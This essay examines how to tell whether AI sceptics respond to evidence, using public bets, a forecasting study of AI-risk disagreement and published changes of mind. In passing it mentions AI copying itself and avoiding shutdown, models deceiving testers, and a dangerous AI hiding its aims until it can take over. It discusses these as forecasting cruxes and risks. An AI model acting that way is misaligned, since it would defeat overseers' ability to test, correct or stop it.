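A bet makes both sides agree on terms, and they usually discover in doing so how vague their claims were. On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus made one with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. They bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

| Level | Tasks |
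| --- | --- |
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twist; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
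| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-level discoveries; turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet between Marcus and Brundage on how many of ten tasks AI will be able to do. If it can do fewer than eight, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If it can do eight or more, Marcus will give $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide, and may take months. The AI can be tailored somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems don't qualify. Any books, screenplays or discoveries that the tasks call for must involve little or no human help. A task counts if AI could do it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has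 tried. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because hardware is hard to predict.

At these odds, the bet favours Brundage only if he is more than 10/11, or 91%, sure of winning. If the tasks were independent and equally hard, he would need to give each one about an 89% chance, including the Nobel-level discovery. The bet favours Marcus if he thinks AI has more than a 9% chance of falling short. Anyone from a mild doubter to a complete disbeliever would take his side at those odds, which is why the terms include a later note that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Even the 91% is a loose guide to Brundage's view, because both men have pledged to give away their full stakes, so the result decides only which charities get the money.

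Most outsiders thought Brundage had been too generous. In Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters together gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. A post from the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduced in *Miles Brundage*, complains that Marcus's public statements make modern AI sound mostly like hype, while the bet lets him win unless AI does some of the hardest things people do. It says AI could make a Nobel-level discovery and Marcus could still claim victory because it hadn't written a good enough book. Marcus would need three failures, not one, but the complaint is fair, because Brundage needs AI to do at least two of the four hardest tasks even if it can do all the others.

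The bet is still open. On 2 September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". Marcus is a party to the bet, and the judges may disagree with him, since they will consider what AI could do with a $1 million budget rather than what it has already done. Several tasks also depend on strict words such as "reliably" and "bug-free". After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof-conversion task, it was narrowed to proofs that build on existing formal libraries. The suggested test for this task requires success on all 20 of 20 papers, so a system that could convert 95% of such papers would have only a 36% chance of passing.

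November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is unlikely to count as the Nobel-level discovery, because Levent Alpöge guided the work. But it suggests that AI may be closer to the proof-conversion task than Marcus's count implies.

The bet's most useful feature may be that Marcus and Brundage agree success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Marcus has therefore named an obtainable result that would count against his view, which makes the view falsifiable by the definition used here. The bet is much worse at measuring how far off he is, because he would win whether AI succeeded at seven tasks or none. If each man had also given a probability for each task, the judges' findings could be used to give him ten scores instead of one.

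### What other bets reveal

Litt's bet shows that this sceptic responds to evidence, at least about mathematics. In March 2025 he began a social media thread mocking inflated predictions about AI, and the discussion led to a wager. By August 2026 he had conceded that AI could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

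A bet is more informative when both sides state their probabilities, as Marcus and Remmelt do in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. (This is a different Marcus.) They define a crash as meeting at least two of three criteria for prominent AI companies with public revenue figures. Remmelt gives a crash about a 25% chance and Marcus about 4%, so a crash would be about six times as probable on Remmelt's view as on Marcus's. No crash would be only 1.3 times as probable on Marcus's view as on Remmelt's, so a win for Marcus would be only weak evidence that he was right.

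Refusing to bet shows very little about what a person believes. Gary Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million on each of the two predictions described above, and Musk didn't answer either time. *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* describes how an investor offered in 2024 to raise the stake to $10 million. But Musk would probably have ignored the offers whatever he believed, since $10 million is a trivial sum to him and a public argument with Marcus has drawbacks. Other people refuse to bet because they can't afford to lose, think gambling is wrong, or don't trust the judges. Bets also don't work for predictions of human extinction, because no one could collect if the prediction came true.

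### The 2024 study of disagreement about AI risk

Opponents can also look for cruxes together. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

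Eleven participants were sceptics about the risk, nine of them superforecasters and two subject experts. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read arguments for worrying about AI and questioned experts. Every two weeks, each participant met an opponent by video call to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and detailed forecasts on four.

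The participants' views hardly changed. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of them attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after GPT-4 came out, rather than to anything their opponents had said.

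The two sides seem to have understood each other's arguments. When the researchers asked participants for the best arguments on each side, the sceptics' summary of the case for concern largely matched the concerned group's own, and vice versa. The institute's 2022 tournament had a similar outcome. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, didn't materially change either side's views.

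The table gives median answers for four possible cruxes. METR, the organisation that evaluates AI systems, was then called ARC Evals.

| By 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes, if no | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes, if no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1%, 0.1% | 25% | 25%, 22.8% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 5% | 1%, 0.02% | 30% | 28%, 16.7% |
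| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 3% | 0.1%, 0.1% | 20% | 6%, 32.4% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12%, 0.10% | 10% | 20%, 23.8% |

(Because these are medians, possibly of different people's answers, the figures in a row needn't average to a group's overall estimate.)

The question about METR was one of the best cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues took the pair of opponents who were typical on this question and calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The reduction is small mainly because the sceptics thought the worrying answer so unlikely, rather than because both sides were stubborn. If METR did find such an AI, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, to 1%. An outsider who wants to know whether a sceptic responds to evidence should look at that rise.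 The sceptic's estimate would still be far below the concerned group's, so a person can respond strongly to evidence and go on disagreeing for a long time.

The lack of change in the sceptics' estimates during the project doesn't show irrationality either. Someone who puts the probability at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%, as noted in the study.

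The row on mathematics shows that sceptics about catastrophe needn't be sceptics about capability. The sceptics gave AI twice the chance of solving novel problems that the concerned group did. AI has since solved many open problems, and if that resolves the forecasting question, the sceptics made the better forecast. But both groups' answers imply that this result shouldn't change their views of the risk very much. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. They disagreed more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

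Both sides said they would be strongly influenced if their own peers changed their minds. This is reasonable, because trusted colleagues may have noticed something new, but it isn't much use to an outsider. If everyone in a group is waiting for the others to change their minds first, the group may respond to evidence more slowly than any of its members would alone.

The sceptics also doubted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that this may not reflect temperament, since people who predict something unprecedented have to rely on theory, while those who doubt it can point to history. Another reader replies that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that people who make them should worry if they can't persuade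 people with good forecasting records.

Joint studies seem to change minds somewhat more often when opponents can run an experiment. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their views, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". The true success rate is probably lower, because Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people and nobody from an abandoned project replied.

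### Williams's doubts and Patel's change of mind

Dan Williams calls his doubts about the speed and scale of AI's effects "responsible AI scepticism". On his account, a responsible sceptic doesn't avoid the evidence by calling today's systems fancy autocomplete, confidently predicting that progress is about to hit a wall, or assuming that human abilities depend on something no machine could have. Williams also grants that none of the arguments for his scepticism is decisive and that his opponents might be right.

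That makes it fairly clear what would count against him. He reports some of this evidence himself, citing METR's assessment that Anthropic's models have improved at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025 and that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. But he expects "slower" progress and "more gradual" change than his opponents do, and if superintelligence arrived in 2034, both sides might say they had been right. To score the disagreement, an outsider would need both sides to give probabilities for particular dates.

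A persistent sceptic may argue that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is a sound reason to start with a low credence, but a sceptic can use it only once. Suppose they start at 1% and then see evidence that is 20 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. They should move to about 17% and use that as the starting point when they weigh the next result. A sceptic who goes back to 1% with each new result is counting the same reason for doubt repeatedly.

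Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, he publicly changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, saying he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He gave AI's rapid advance in mathematics as a major reason.

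An outsider can assess this change because Patel stated his old view, his new one and the evidence that moved him. They can first check whether the change was too large. If, say, he had gone from 20% to 60% on superintelligence by 2030, that would be justified only if he had previously given such progress in mathematics at most a one in three chance. The evidence must also bear on the conclusion. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about work that no computer can check, and Patel says that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. His forecast about AI researchers will be the earliest test. If AI is still clearly behind the best human researchers in the field at the end of 2028, he will have moved too far.

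Changing one's mind isn't a virtue in itself. Someone who switches sides after every headline is as hard to learn from as someone who never changes their view. Erdil has kept a median date of 2040 for full automation while stating what he expects to happen before then, and he may be responding to evidence just as well as Patel.

### Predictions of catastrophe

Some critics say that predictions of AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable too. Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, has made this criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The criticism is strongest against the idea that a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to take over. Good behaviour then seems to fit the prediction as well as bad behaviour does, and the decisive evidence would come too late to be useful.

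An untestable prediction of catastrophe can still be true, and the opposite prediction is also untestable, since years of safe AI wouldn't prove that a much more powerful system would be safe. But neither point is a reason to expect catastrophe. A better reply to the charge of unfalsifiability is to name evidence that could arrive in time, as the concerned group in the 2023 project did. Its median member's estimate of the risk would fall to 2% if researchers solved the problem of aligning AI with human goals by 2030, and to 6% if respected alignment researchers changed their minds.

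Carlsmith has noted that it is tempting to accept empirical arguments for concern but only a priori arguments for comfort. Someone who does this becomes more worried whenever a model deceives its testers, but when a model behaves honestly, they say only a theoretical guarantee could reassure them. This breaks the rule that a result can support a view only if its absence would count against that view.

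Evidence may justify only a small reduction in a sceptic's confidence. Suppose someone gives a 25% chance that a certain model is dangerous, and thinks a dangerous model would look dangerous in 5% of tests, while a safe one never would. After one clean test, their estimate should fall only to 24%. After 20 independent clean tests, it should be 11%. If they instead think a dangerous model would have a 50% chance of passing every possible test, they resemble a sceptic who distrusts all benchmarks, because they have one explanation that would account for every clean result. Clean results should still move them from 25% towards 14%, but they can coherently refuse to go any lower.

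The same standard applies to people who are confident that AI is safe. If they dismiss each case of deception as a quirk of an artificial test, they can't count good behaviour in artificial tests as reassurance.

### Declining to give a number

Some people refuse to give probabilities, often for good reasons. They may know that others will quote a rough guess as if it were a measurement, or they may think they lack the expertise. Several of the sceptics in the 2023 project said they lacked expertise on technical questions, though they gave numbers anyway.

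A deeper objection is that one number can't express ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that certainly has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. CSET thinks that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, and recommends reporting both figures, which it calls belief and plausibility. Someone who thinks this way might pay up to 1/6 of a dollar for a bet that pays a dollar on a star, and demand at least 4/6 of a dollar to sell one. They would refuse to bet at any price in between, and that isn't obviously irrational.

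Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind the 2024 study, argues for putting numbers on forecasts in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. People who make decisions about AI rely on forecasts whether or not anyone states them, and a stated forecast at least lets others see the starting point. That is a good reason for governments to ask for numerical forecasts, but it doesn't oblige every critic to give one.

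One refusal to give a number is only a weak sign that a sceptic ignores evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain sceptic does so, and that 60% of people who ignore evidence would refuse to give a number, compared with 40% of those who respond to it. A refusal raises the 30% only to 39%. The outsider can then ask for something easier, such as a range, which of two results would surprise the sceptic more, or what AI could do next year that would make them reconsider. Any of these answers would give the outsider something to check. If the sceptic refuses them all, and keeps refusing as new results come in, it becomes much more likely that no result would change their mind, though their arguments could still be right.
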